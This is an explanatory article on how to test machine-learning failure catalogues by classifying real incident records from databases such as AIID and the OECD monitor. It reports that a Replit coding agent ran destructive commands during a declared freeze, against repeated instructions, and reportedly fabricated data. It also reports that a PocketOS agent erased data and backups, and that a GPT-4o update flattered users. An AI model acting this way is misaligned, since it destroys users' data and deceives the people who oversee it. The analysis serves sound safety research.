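# Testing machine-learning failure catalogues by classifying real incident records

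## What the test does and what it can show

A failure catalogue lists the ways a machine-learning system can fail. Before deploying a system, engineers use such lists as checklists for hazard analysis, which means working out how the system could do damage. One way to test a catalogue is to sort records of real incidents into its categories and see what does not fit. The test takes few resources because the records are public. But it is easy to get wrong, because much of their information comes from news reports whose writers had no access to the inner workings of the system that failed.

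In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent (a language model that writes software and runs commands itself) on the platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reported, based on Lemkin's posts, that the agent changed live systems during a declared freeze on all changes and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of submissions reviewed by human editors, lists the event as *Incident 1152*. According to its description, the agent had reportedly been told repeatedly to change nothing. According to *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's news-based incident monitor (AIM), the agent also fabricated data.

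The test tries to assign a real incident, here the Replit event, to a row of a failure checklist. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) wrote for Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, has seventeen rows. Eleven require an adversary, and no public account of the Replit event mentions one. The other six are reward hacking, side effects, distributional shifts, natural adversarial examples, common corruption and incomplete testing. Side effects comes closest. It covers a system trained by trial and reward that disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal, like a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. But nobody had told the robot to leave the vase alone. Incomplete testing also fits, though it would fit almost any failure in the field. The list has no row for an agent that acts against an explicit instruction or for one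 with more access than it should have, which is unsurprising for a list from 2019.

A coder is the person or language model that assigns incidents to categories. If the coder assigns an incident to "side effects", the choice may be correct, or it may be a forced fit, meaning that the category does not describe the incident. If the coder chooses no category, the incident is residue, meaning that it is in scope and documented well enough to classify but fits none of the categories. Much of the difficulty of the test is in distinguishing correct choices, forced fits and residue.

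### What a catalogue is for

Such a list is usually part of a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from safety engineering. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) describe the method in three steps in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. The analyst lists the functions of each component or the steps of a process, then the ways each can go wrong (the failure modes), and finally the cause and impact of each failure mode. For a coding agent, one function might be "run the commands the user has authorised". Its failure modes would include running a command the user has forbidden, running a permitted command on the wrong database, and reporting success after a command has failed.

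A catalogue supplies candidate rows that an analyst starting from nothing might forget. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) recommends taking each category and asking whether it can occur in the system at hand, under what conditions, and whether some control would catch it. If a category is missing, the analyst may never ask these questions about it. Such omissions can matter at some scale. Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues report that Microsoft changed its software development process for the whole organisation on the basis of the 2019 list.

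Classifying incidents reverses the usual order of FMEA, because the failure has already happened. As Li and colleagues point out, someone working from public reports cannot examine the components, functions or control actions of the system involved. They often start with the effect, which is the last column of the FMEA table, and have to reconstruct the other columns.

### Failure mode, cause and harm

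The Replit event shows why those columns are separate. The failure mode was that the agent ran destructive commands during a freeze. The harm was lost data and a disrupted business. The cause is less clear. The freeze may have existed only as a sentence in the conversation, with nothing in the platform to enforce it, or the instruction may have lost influence over the model's output as the session grew longer. Either cause would produce the same failure mode and the same harm, but they would need quite different repairs. The same harm could also follow from another failure mode, such as an agent confusing a test database with the live one.

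Published taxonomies differ in which of the three they sort. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides the main ones into those that classify why an incident occurred and those that classify what harm it did. What a test can find depends on which kind of taxonomy it uses. The Replit event would fit easily under "financial loss", but an engineer could not learn from that whether their checklist had a row for the failure.

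Some lists mix the columns. In Microsoft's seventeen rows, model stealing is an attack, incomplete testing is an omission by the developer and therefore a cause, and side effects are effects. Li and colleagues use "sociotechnical failure mode" broadly enough to include both malicious use by a person and a model's false output. Such lists can still be useful, but one incident can belong in two rows without any error by the coder, and two coders can disagree because one looked for a cause and the other for a failure mode.

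### The catalogues that recur

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduced Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), a taxonomy that links a system's purpose and methods to the technical causes of its failure. Each label is marked "known" or "potential". *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) categorized 283 cases of AI products that did not work. Its ten categories include conceptually impossible tasks, missing safety features and overstated capabilities. The cases came from AIAAIC, a manually curated public repository of AI incidents and controversies.

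The CSET harm taxonomy, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) presents the two MIT taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records which entity caused a risk, whether it did so intentionally, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks into seven areas of harm. Slattery and colleagues built both from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier documents, not from incidents.

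The newest of the group is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks in AI agents that OWASP (2025), a software-security organisation, released in December 2025. At the launch, OWASP paired its entries with real events, such as tool misuse with an incident involving Amazon's coding assistant Q. These pairings show that the entries have real examples, but they do not test the list, because OWASP wrote the entries in response to risks that agents had already shown, and the incidents that prompt an entry can be expected to fit it.

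Sidhu and colleagues note that even the taxonomies AIID hosts (CSET, GMF and MIT) have been applied to only part of the database.

Microsoft's 2019 list has been checked less thoroughly. Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues revised it after feedback from Microsoft's own teams, 23 external partners, standards organisations and governments, and warned that it might be incomplete. A short literature search found no later published test of it on incident records. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) discusses its rows as candidate entries for the software industry's standard list of weaknesses, which is a different use from classifying incidents.

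The nearest thing to a test is a count in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a review of the 92 incidents then in AIID. Eight involved some malicious intent. In two of those, the only possible malicious agent was the AI itself, and in a third, someone used AI-generated video and audio to misrepresent a public official, which is not an attack on a machine-learning system. That leaves at most five incidents for the eleven rows that Microsoft's list gives to attackers. The 84 incidents without malicious intent would have to fit into the other six rows, and we cannot tell from the count whether they would. The malicious share has probably grown since then. Li and colleagues found malicious use to be a prevalent failure mode in their 499 incidents with generative AI.

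Microsoft later published a separate taxonomy for AI agents, and its revision gives some idea of how quickly such a list can become incomplete. The first version, published in April 2025, was based largely on interviews, threat modelling and early operational experience. Microsoft added seven categories in June 2026, after its red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses) had worked on deployed agents for a year. The evidence for these additions came from deliberate attacks rather than incident records.

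### Why a misfit counts for more than a fit

A catalogue is complete if every failure within its scope has a category. A single well-documented incident that is in scope but fits no category refutes a claim of completeness. No number of incidents that fit can prove the claim, because the next one may not fit.

If a share *g* of failures has no category, the chance that *n* randomly drawn failures all fit is (1 − *g*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When one failure in twenty has no category, twenty incidents will all fit about 36% of the time, and a hundred will all fit less than 1% of the time. A hundred incidents that all fit are therefore decent evidence against a gap that large. They are hardly any evidence against a gap of one in a thousand, because the same result would then occur about 90% of the time. Incident databases are also not random samples, because some kinds of failure reach them far more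 often than others.

A perfect score can mean even less than this suggests. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 public disclosures about AI agents, marked 36 as outside the scope of the OWASP list, and gave each of the remaining 451 at least one OWASP code. Fixed rules assigned some of the codes, and a record could have several. A second reviewer could see the curator's labels while checking them, so the team reports no agreement statistics. Only 184 of the 487 records involve actual harm; most of the rest are vulnerabilities and research demonstrations. The mapping does not prove that the list is complete, and the team does not claim it does. The ten entries may cover the field, or they may be so broad that hardly anything could fall outside them.

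That second possibility is a general problem, because anyone can make a catalogue complete by adding a row called "other" or by drawing the rows very wide. The MIT causal taxonomy has an "other" level under entity, intent and timing, which covers both risks that arise from the interaction of people and AI and risks described too vaguely to place. No incident can refute a scheme like that, so a tester has to look inside "other" and separate the two groups. The same issue arises in an early CSET scheme with three causative factors (specification, robustness and assurance). The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists the factor as "unknown/unclear" for 22 of its 100 incidents. The reports on those 22 held too little information to assign a factor, so they don't count as incidents that the scheme failed to fit.

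In practice, a defender of the catalogue can avoid refutation by stretching a definition, so that the deleted database counts as a side effect, or by ruling the incident out of scope. Either move may be reasonable in a given case, but a tester who allows them after seeing the incident will never find a misfit. The tester therefore has to fix the definitions and the scope before coding starts.

Hardly anyone claims that these lists are complete. Microsoft disclaimed completeness in 2019, and a top ten is a selection by its nature. Merely showing that a list is incomplete is therefore less interesting than it sounds. But an analyst who works down a checklist and stops at the bottom is relying on it as though it were complete, despite any disclaimer, and needs to know roughly how much it leaves out.

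### Kinds and occurrences

A catalogue's coverage is the share of failures it has a category for. That share can be calculated by counting either the kinds of failure or every occurrence.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Has a row in X | Has a row in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | yes | no |
| B | 25 | yes | yes |
| C | 10 | no | yes |
| D | 4 | no | yes |
| E | 1 | no | yes |
| Coverage of kinds | | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
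| Coverage of occurrences | | 85 of 100 (85%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

X is a much better list when we count occurrences, but Y is better when we count kinds. Counting kinds usually suits hazard analysis better, because a checklist is meant to raise questions and the rare kind E may be the one that kills people. Counting occurrences is necessary for estimating what share of next year's incidents a list would flag.

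A weakness of counting kinds is that the result depends on how the coder divides them. If the coder splits kind A into three, there are seven kinds, and X and Y each cover four. X's coverage rises from 40% to 57% and Y's falls from 80% to 57%, even though the incidents are the same.

Real cases raise the same question. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent misread a routine task and erased a rental-management company's live data and backups. This counts as a second occurrence of the Replit failure if the kind is "agent deletes live data", but not if disobeying an instruction and misreading a task are different kinds.

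In real data, occurrences also cluster in certain kinds of failure. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page shows generalisation failure as a known cause in 68 incidents and unsafe exposure or access in 47. Without its generalisation row, GMF would lack only one kind of failure, but coders would lose a label on 68 incidents. Few of those incidents would become residue, though, because GMF coders give several causes to one incident. Pittaras and McGregor averaged 3.78 causes per incident in their first batch of 41. So a tester also has to say whether an incident counts as covered when one of its causes has a row, or only when all of them do.

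### The steps in order

1. Fix the version of the catalogue, its scope and the claim under test, and write down in advance what will count as a misfit.
2. Choose the incident records, leaving out those from which someone built the catalogue.
3. Assign each incident a cause or a failure mode, whichever the catalogue sorts, and keep "too little information" apart from "no category fits".
4. Have at least two coders work independently, and measure how far they agree beyond what chance would give.
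5. Go through the residue case by case, and check the incidents that did fit for forced fits.
6. Estimate coverage, by kinds and by occurrences, with a margin of error.
7. Work out which failures seldom reach a database at all, and how that limits the estimate.
8. Compare the result with records that came about in some other way than through public reporting.

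## Choosing the incident records

A hundred records from AIID would test a catalogue differently from a hundred records from the OECD's monitor, AIM. Human editors decide what counts as one event in AIID and write it up. AIM's records are groups of news articles assembled by software, and language models are used to identify which groups concern harm. A tester therefore needs to know how each source produces its records before sampling from it.

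### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a report to AIID, and most submissions are news articles. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. "Alleged" means that the editors do not establish whether each claim is true. "Implicated" means roughly that the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without the system. The editors count a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard contained the event.

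In AIID, a report is a source document, while an incident is the editors' own short account of an event and can have many reports attached. If an event leads to a lawsuit or recall, the editors attach the news to the existing incident. They file material about a risk that has not led to an event, such as a paper on a theoretical attack, as an "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed that class because such material had piled up in the review queue in the two years after the database opened. For systems that fail in the same way many times, they also proposed the "variant", a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. Since editors can file a repeat as a variant, the number of incidents in AIID is lower than the number of times something went wrong.

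*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in AIID around the middle of 2026, almost twice the 750 or so available for *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). Of the 5,866 submissions up to the 2026 count, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, or about forty each. Most of these contributors seem to submit what they happen to read, so a sample from AIID partly reflects what a fairly small group reads.

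### The OECD monitor

AIM starts from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out what happens to the events that Event Registry has tagged with AI concepts:

1. A small language model removes events that seem irrelevant. A larger one then labels the remaining events as incident, hazard or unrelated, using a summary of each.
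2. The models label every article in the event separately, this time from its text. The event takes the most common label among its articles.
3. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as harm type and country, using three of the articles.
4. Software finds the ten existing summaries closest to the new one, and a language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

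An incident in AIM is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Each event's label is set by a vote across the articles about it, so it depends partly on how journalists wrote the story. In the OECD's example, a model first labelled an event an incident, but the label changed to hazard because two of the event's three articles read like reports of hazards. A real accident could be labelled a hazard if most of the coverage focused on what might happen next.

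AIM collects articles on an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, although comparing summaries should catch some of them. Mengesha and colleagues think the window has a real effect on the counts, because coverage of one incident often goes on for months or years. They also found that AIM contains many "composite narratives", which explain a pattern or a possible vulnerability without reporting a particular event.

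An earlier count put AIM at 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, or 14,530 entries in total. The number has risen since then. The OECD's page gives the inflow as about ten entries a day in one place and thirty in another, or roughly 300 to 900 a month.

### AIAAIC

According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of artificial intelligence. It is now an open repository, but its scope still suits that purpose. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident, which is a sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis and that causes or might cause harm.

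The curators review submissions by hand. On the submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC asks especially for cases with demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. A tester will therefore find entries in which people objected to the use of an algorithm that worked as its makers intended. AIAAIC had more than 1,000 entries according to a self-description quoted in beSpacific's blog post *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, but that figure is rough and old. A tester who needs a current number can count the entries in AIAAIC's public spreadsheet.

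| | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a record starts | Someone submits a report | A news service groups articles | Curators collect cases and review submissions |
| Who decides what one event is | Human editors | Software and a language model | Human curators |
| Harm that did not happen | Near harm is an incident; a mere risk is an issue | Hazard, a separate class | Same class as actual harm |
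| Entries | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | More than 1,000 (old figure) |
| How to get the data | Download of the whole database | Up to 100 results at a time | Spreadsheet that anyone can copy |

### One source or several

AIM has ten times as many entries as AIID, but it may not cover ten times as many events. Mengesha and colleagues expect the two databases to draw on largely the same news. Both include the deletion at Replit, for instance. Anyone who pools sources without first matching records across them will count well-publicised events two or three times.

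Pooling sources is worth the work when the aim is to find as many kinds of failure as possible. It mostly complicates estimates of each kind's share, because the sources count events by different rules and a pooled percentage mixes them. For a general catalogue, AIID is probably the better main source, since its editors have already done much of the grouping. AIM and AIAAIC can supply further examples of failures that fit no category. A catalogue that covers only AI agents or only vehicles may need a specialised source, such as the Agent Incident Registry or regulators' crash records.

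### What counts as one failure

Whether a tester counts database entries or distinct cases can change a result more than the choice of database does. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. In AIM they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite narratives and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

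AIID had 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and even these human-edited records varied in type. Six of the 2025 records described individual people, three reported safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three were composite narratives. The team also had a language model estimate how many harmful conversations the 12 records covered, and it gave a range of 10,014 to 110,025. Two of the composites accounted for nearly all of that, and one of them was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The count for 2025 could therefore be six people, 12 records or more than ten thousand conversations, depending on what is counted.

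A sensible unit for testing a catalogue is one event or continuous episode in which a particular system failed. The tester should merge entries that share the same system, organisation using it, place and date. Court cases and recalls belong with the event that led to them, so the tester may need to search AIM by name for entries from months later.

This rule is hard to apply to some entries, and Paeth and colleagues give several examples from AIID. One covers an American regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Such reports often group crashes without the details needed to tell them apart. Another is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal has no clear beginning or end, and one could count it as a single event or as one event per family.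 In a third, YouTube reportedly recommended election-fraud videos disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. It is unclear whether this harmed any single viewer, even if the overall effect was harmful.

A workable rule is to split an entry only when the reports describe its parts well enough to classify each separately, and otherwise to count it once. Under that rule, the Dutch case counts once, and so does the Autopilot investigation unless its reports distinguish the crashes. The sample should exclude articles about trends with no identifiable event, though these may name real events that the tester can look up.

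AIID can also contain the same event twice on purpose. Atherton and McGregor allow one incident record for a whole campaign, such as a run of political deepfakes, and another for a single episode within it. They ask editors to link the two as related incidents, so a tester can follow the links to find the overlap.

Here is how much the rule can matter, using an invented sample of 30 AIM entries:

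| What the entries describe | Entries | Events | Occurrences | Does the catalogue have a row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robotaxi collision, in the news for months | 9 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Twelve unrelated failures | 12 | 12 | 12 | yes |
| Four articles about trends | 4 | 0 | 0 | the coder picked one |
| Four other unrelated failures | 4 | 4 | 4 | no |
| An inquiry into 14 crashes with one driving system | 1 | 1 | 14 | no |
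| Total | 30 | 18 | 31 | |
| Share with a row | 25 of 30 (83%) | 13 of 18 (72%) | 13 of 31 (42%) | |

The same catalogue and the same reading of every article give 83%, 72% or 42%, depending on the counting rule. Much of the range comes from the crashes in the inquiry, which have no row in the catalogue. If they had one, the share by occurrences would rise from 42% to 87%. Five entries have no row under any counting rule, and an engineer who wants to improve the catalogue needs those five more than the percentage. Someone judging a published test should look for the counting rule and the list of entries that didn't fit, and should distrust a percentage reported without them.

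### Near misses, hazards and scope

The test should include near misses, because a self-driving car that runs a red light has failed even if it hits nobody. AIID lists such an event, involving Uber's cars, as Incident 8. Near misses are harder to find in AIM because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. A tester has to look for them among the hazards, which make up 37% of all entries.

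Including every hazard would be a mistake, though, because many involve no failure, such as a forecast or a warning about a technology. A reasonable test is whether a system in real use did something wrong. This excludes laboratory demonstrations, which show that a failure is possible but not that it has occurred in use. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to leave out failures that stay inside testing, but they describe this as a presumption, not a ban. The three safety tests among the chatbot matches got in anyway, so the tester has to apply the rule again.

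The next choice is which systems to include. AIID's definition of an AI system includes the rules, databases, human operators and workflows around a model, and AIAAIC also covers plain automation. A catalogue of machine-learning failures need not cover a benefits calculator programmed with fixed rules. It is often unclear from news reports whether a system learned from data. Marking those cases "unknown" and calculating the result with and without them is better than guessing.

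Misuse causes more trouble because there is so much of it. Paeth and colleagues describe the problem for GMF: it sorts the technical causes of failures, but AIID also holds incidents in which nothing technical failed. If a fraudster clones a voice and the software produces a perfect copy, there is no technical failure for GMF to classify. Counting that incident as residue would make GMF appear to have a gap, when it was never meant to cover such cases. The same scam also falls outside the attacker rows in Microsoft's 2019 list, because its target is a person. It would be in scope for a list that includes malicious use. If an attacker manipulates a support chatbot into handing over someone's account, however, the system itself has done something it should not have done, so Microsoft's list ought to cover it.

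The tester should choose incident records that fall within the catalogue's stated scope. If the catalogue has no stated scope, the tester has to set one and say so.

### Random samples and samples by category

The simplest design is a random sample from a dated copy of the database. The date matters because editors continually add, merge and correct records. With AIID, a tester can remove duplicates from the whole list before drawing the sample. This is hardly practical for AIM's 14,530 entries. Without this step, an event with nine entries is nine times as likely to be drawn as an event with one. The tester can correct for this by drawing entries at random, searching for the other entries on each event drawn, and giving an event with *k* entries the weight 1/*k*.

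Random samples often miss rare failures. If a kind of failure accounts for one incident in a hundred, a random sample of a hundred incidents has a 63% chance of including it. A tester can improve the odds of finding failures in small sectors by drawing the same number of incidents from each sector, for example twenty, so that medicine and farming get as many as social media. To estimate how common each failure is overall, the tester has to weight each sector by its share of the database. The tester could also group incidents by year, country or type of harm.

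Grouping incidents by the categories of the catalogue under test would not work, because it excludes the residue, the incidents that no category fits. If a tester takes twenty incidents from each of GMF's failure causes, every incident in the sample already has a GMF label, so the tester will find no residue even if it makes up half the database. Such a sample can still show whether coders agree on the labels or whether the first coder forced some of the fits, but it cannot show that the catalogue is missing anything.

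Searching a database for "data poisoning" or "reward hacking" is a less obvious form of the same mistake, because it finds the incidents whose reports use the catalogue's own words. Using only incidents that someone has already classified is also risky. In 2024, 188 of AIID's 750 or so incidents had GMF labels, and Paeth and colleagues say that annotators need not apply GMF where no technical failure caused the harm. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the labelled incidents have already been filtered, and an annotator could easily skip awkward cases along with irrelevant ones.

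The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts taxonomies under its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), which asks that categories "map meaningfully" to incidents or hazards already in the database and gives preference to taxonomies that someone has already applied to them. A taxonomy chosen because it suits AIID's incidents is likely to classify them well, so its score on those incidents is weak evidence of how well it would classify failures elsewhere.

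### Splitting by date

The best way to avoid testing a catalogue on incidents that its rows were written to fit is to finalize the catalogue first and use only incidents that happened afterwards. Machine-learning researchers similarly test models on data that was not used to train them. For GMF, this excludes the 41 incidents in Pittaras and McGregor's first batch.

The relevant date is that of the event, because AIID may add an incident years after it happened, and the catalogue's makers could have read about it in the news before it was added. For the dates in the database, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the event or of the first harm, but to fall back on the date of a lawsuit, a first report or even an article's publication if nothing better is available. A fallback date can make an old event appear to fall after the cut-off. Cases near the cut-off are worth checking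 against the original reports, and those without a reliable date should be excluded.

A split by date doesn't separate gaps that a list had from the start from gaps that appeared as it aged. If the Replit deletion fits no row in Microsoft's 2019 list, either could be the reason. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that a taxonomy based on technology from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". The reason hardly matters to an engineer deciding whether to use the list today. Judging how well its makers did their job requires a second sample, made up of incidents from before the cut-off that they did not use. This sample is an easier test because the makers may have known of the incidents anyway, but new technology cannot explain a misfit in it.

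Changes in the databases can also look like changes in failures. The AI Incident Database calls its admission criteria "adaptive" and adds rules over time, and the latest version of its editors' guide dates from October 2026. It also describes an early round of collecting in which people searched Google and read the first three pages of results. The OECD replaced AIM's older machine-learning classifier with language models in November 2024, then began to relabel earlier entries by the new method. News coverage changes too. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, from the OECD, shows that some of the 14 themes in AIM's coverage take a growing share over time while others shrink. If residue rises after the cut-off, a tester should check whether the database would have admitted the new incidents that don't fit the catalogue under its earlier rules.

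The number of remaining incidents depends on the catalogue's age. Microsoft's 2019 list leaves more than six years of events. OWASP's list for AI agents, published in December 2025, leaves about ten months. A tester using the OWASP list may have to take every suitable incident from that period instead of a sample.

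## Assigning a failure cause from a public report

The coder reads each sampled record and decides why the system failed. This is the hardest step in the test. Journalists can usually find out what harm occurred, because somebody suffered it and is willing to talk. But the people best placed to explain the failure mostly work for the company that built the system, and sometimes even they don't know the cause.

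The published cause can also change long after the event. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. IEEE Spectrum's *Uber Robocar Kills Pedestrian, Despite Presence of Safety Driver* reported that the local police chief at first suspected Uber was not at fault. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* collects 25 reports on the crash, and their explanations differ. In one, experts call it a "catastrophic failure" of the technology. Others attribute it to the software that decides how the car reacts to objects it has detected, to the handover between car and driver, or to the safety driver, who was probably streaming a television show. In November 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released more than 400 pages of documents on the crash. Beene and Levin (2019) drew on these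 in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* to report that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise jaywalkers.

Several of these explanations can be true together. For example, the software may have misread the scene while the driver was looking away. But a coder who had only the earliest reports could reasonably have concluded that no system failed. Few incidents get a federal investigation, as this crash did.

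### How GMF gets from a report to a cause

Pittaras and McGregor designed GMF for reports that leave out the cause. It consists of three linked lists. The goals list covers what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition. The methods list covers the techniques it used, such as a transformer or collaborative filtering (recommending what similar users liked). The failure causes list covers technical reasons for the harm, such as distributional bias (skewed training data) or concept drift (changes in the world that make what the model learned out of date). Each entry has a name of one to three words and a description of up to about thirty words. The entries are deliberately general, such as "clustering" instead of a particular clustering algorithm, so that they apply to many incidents.

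The coder starts with the fact that is easiest to establish and uses it to infer the harder ones:

1. Read the reports and label the system's goal, which is nearly always clear.
2. Look up earlier AIID incidents with the same goal and note the methods that coders assigned to them.
3. Gather what specialists know about systems of this kind.
4. Choose the likely methods, using the reports, the earlier labels and the specialists' knowledge.
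5. Use the chosen methods to refine the set of earlier incidents.
6. Choose the likely failure causes, using all of the above and the causes that coders assigned to those earlier incidents.

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate this with incident 72 in the AIID. The reports show that it involved a translation system, so the coder retrieves other translation incidents and asks specialists how such systems work and where they tend to fail. The specialists' answers suggest methods and causes that no journalist mentioned.

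For each label, the coder marks the passages that support it, explains the choice in comments, and picks a confidence level. "Known" means that the coder is almost certain the label applies, and "potential" means that it probably does. An investigator need not have confirmed a cause for the coder to mark it "known". Other coders can later raise or lower the level.

This is a sensible way to get the most out of thin reports, but parts of it suit building a database better than testing a catalogue. Suppose one coder wrongly blames a translation error on a limited dataset. Later coders who see that label may repeat it for similar incidents, until ten incidents appear to support one guess. Earlier labels also encourage coders to force unusual incidents into familiar categories. Pittaras and McGregor also let their coders create and change categories as they went, so an incident that fitted no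 category could get a new one. A tester using GMF has to freeze the list of categories before coding starts. It's also best to keep coders from seeing the existing labels, which AIID shows on the same page as the reports.

### What the first trial found

In the first trial, machine-learning and AI safety specialists with PhD-level training applied GMF to 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the database at the time. They assigned each incident an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. They marked 48.68% of the labels as known and 51.32% as potential.

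These averages give about 304 labels, of which 49 are goals, 100 are methods and 155 are failure causes. About 148 of the 304, or roughly half, were known. Goals are the easiest to label, and if all 49 goal labels were known, only 99 of the other 255 labels were, or 39%. The share for failure causes alone could be lower still, because coders infer causes partly from methods they have already had to infer. The overall figure of about half therefore probably overstates the known share of failure causes, which matter most in hazard analysis.

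Later labels show the same pattern. The AI Incident Database's GMF page lists autonomous driving as a known goal in 37 incidents, but lists no potential goal in more than one. Methods are less certain. Convolutional neural networks, a common design for image recognition, are a known method in 47 incidents and a potential one in 39.

| Most common known causes | Incidents | Most common potential causes | Incidents |
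|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalisation failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

The known causes tend to be things an outsider such as a journalist can observe, like a system exposing private data or handling an unfamiliar situation badly. Three of the five potential causes arise during development: too little data, data that left out relevant attributes, and underfitting, where the model didn't learn the pattern well enough. Outsiders rarely see these, so a tester who counts only known causes will underestimate how often failures begin in development.

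GMF was developed on these 41 incidents, so the trial mainly shows how much specialists have to infer, even when they can take their time over a small batch.

### What coverage means when coders infer the cause

Suppose a tester finds that a catalogue has a category for 90% of the incidents in a sample. For some of those incidents, the evidence identifies the cause and the catalogue has a category for it. For others, the tester has only found a plausible category. A plausible match is a much weaker result, because an expert with a long list can nearly always find one.

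Inference can even raise a catalogue's score. Here are two invented samples of 100 incidents with the same mix of failures, where one sample has more informative reports:

| | Better reports | Worse reports |
|---|---|---|
| Known cause, with a row | 50 | 25 |
| Known cause, without a row | 10 | 5 |
| Inferred cause, with a row | 40 | 70 |
| Coverage of all incidents | 90% | 95% |
| Coverage where the cause is known | 50 of 60 (83%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

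The catalogue scores higher when reports say too little about the cause and coders have to infer it. The table assumes that every inferred cause is in the catalogue. This is close to what happens when coders infer causes by looking through the catalogue, because they are unlikely to guess a cause that isn't listed.

Counting only incidents with known causes removes this effect but tends to select those with an official investigation or a lawsuit, such as fatal crashes, which may involve different kinds of failure from the rest. A published test should therefore give both percentages, and readers should be wary if it gives only the higher one.

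Allowing several causes per incident adds to the problem. If a coder infers three causes, each with an independent 60% chance of being right, there is a 94% chance that at least one is right but only a 22% chance that all three are. The GMF trial had close to four causes per incident, which makes "at least one category fits" an easy standard to meet.

Inferred labels are still useful in hazard analysis, because an engineer can check their own system for a limited dataset whether or not that caused somebody else's failure. But a plausible guess is poor evidence that a catalogue is complete or that it has a gap. If the coder only suspects a cause that isn't listed, the true cause may still be in the catalogue.

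### Facts that nobody can recover

Better reporting would reduce the guesswork but wouldn't end it. Drawing on their experience of running AIID, Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable from information that is unattainable. A model's design and settings are often unavailable because the company hasn't published them. Other facts are unattainable, for instance because the system never logged them or somebody destroyed the logs. Customers may also have modified a system in ways its developer never saw. Paeth and colleagues conclude that some information would be missing even if the law required companies to report incidents.

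Sometimes the developer has the data and still isn't sure what caused a failure, and an outside coder can't expect to do better from news reports. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have caused the problem in combination.

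Paeth and colleagues find similar uncertainty about the link between a system and a harm. Saying that a system caused a harm means that the harm would not have happened without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened. In the Dutch benefits scandal, for example, officials might have accused some of the same families without the algorithm. The extent of harm is often uncertain too, because nobody knows how many people a system affected. With intangible harms, such as a violation of rights, it can be hard to tell whether harm occurred or was only possible. Weighting incidents by severity brings all this uncertainty into the result, which is a good reason to report an unweighted count as well.

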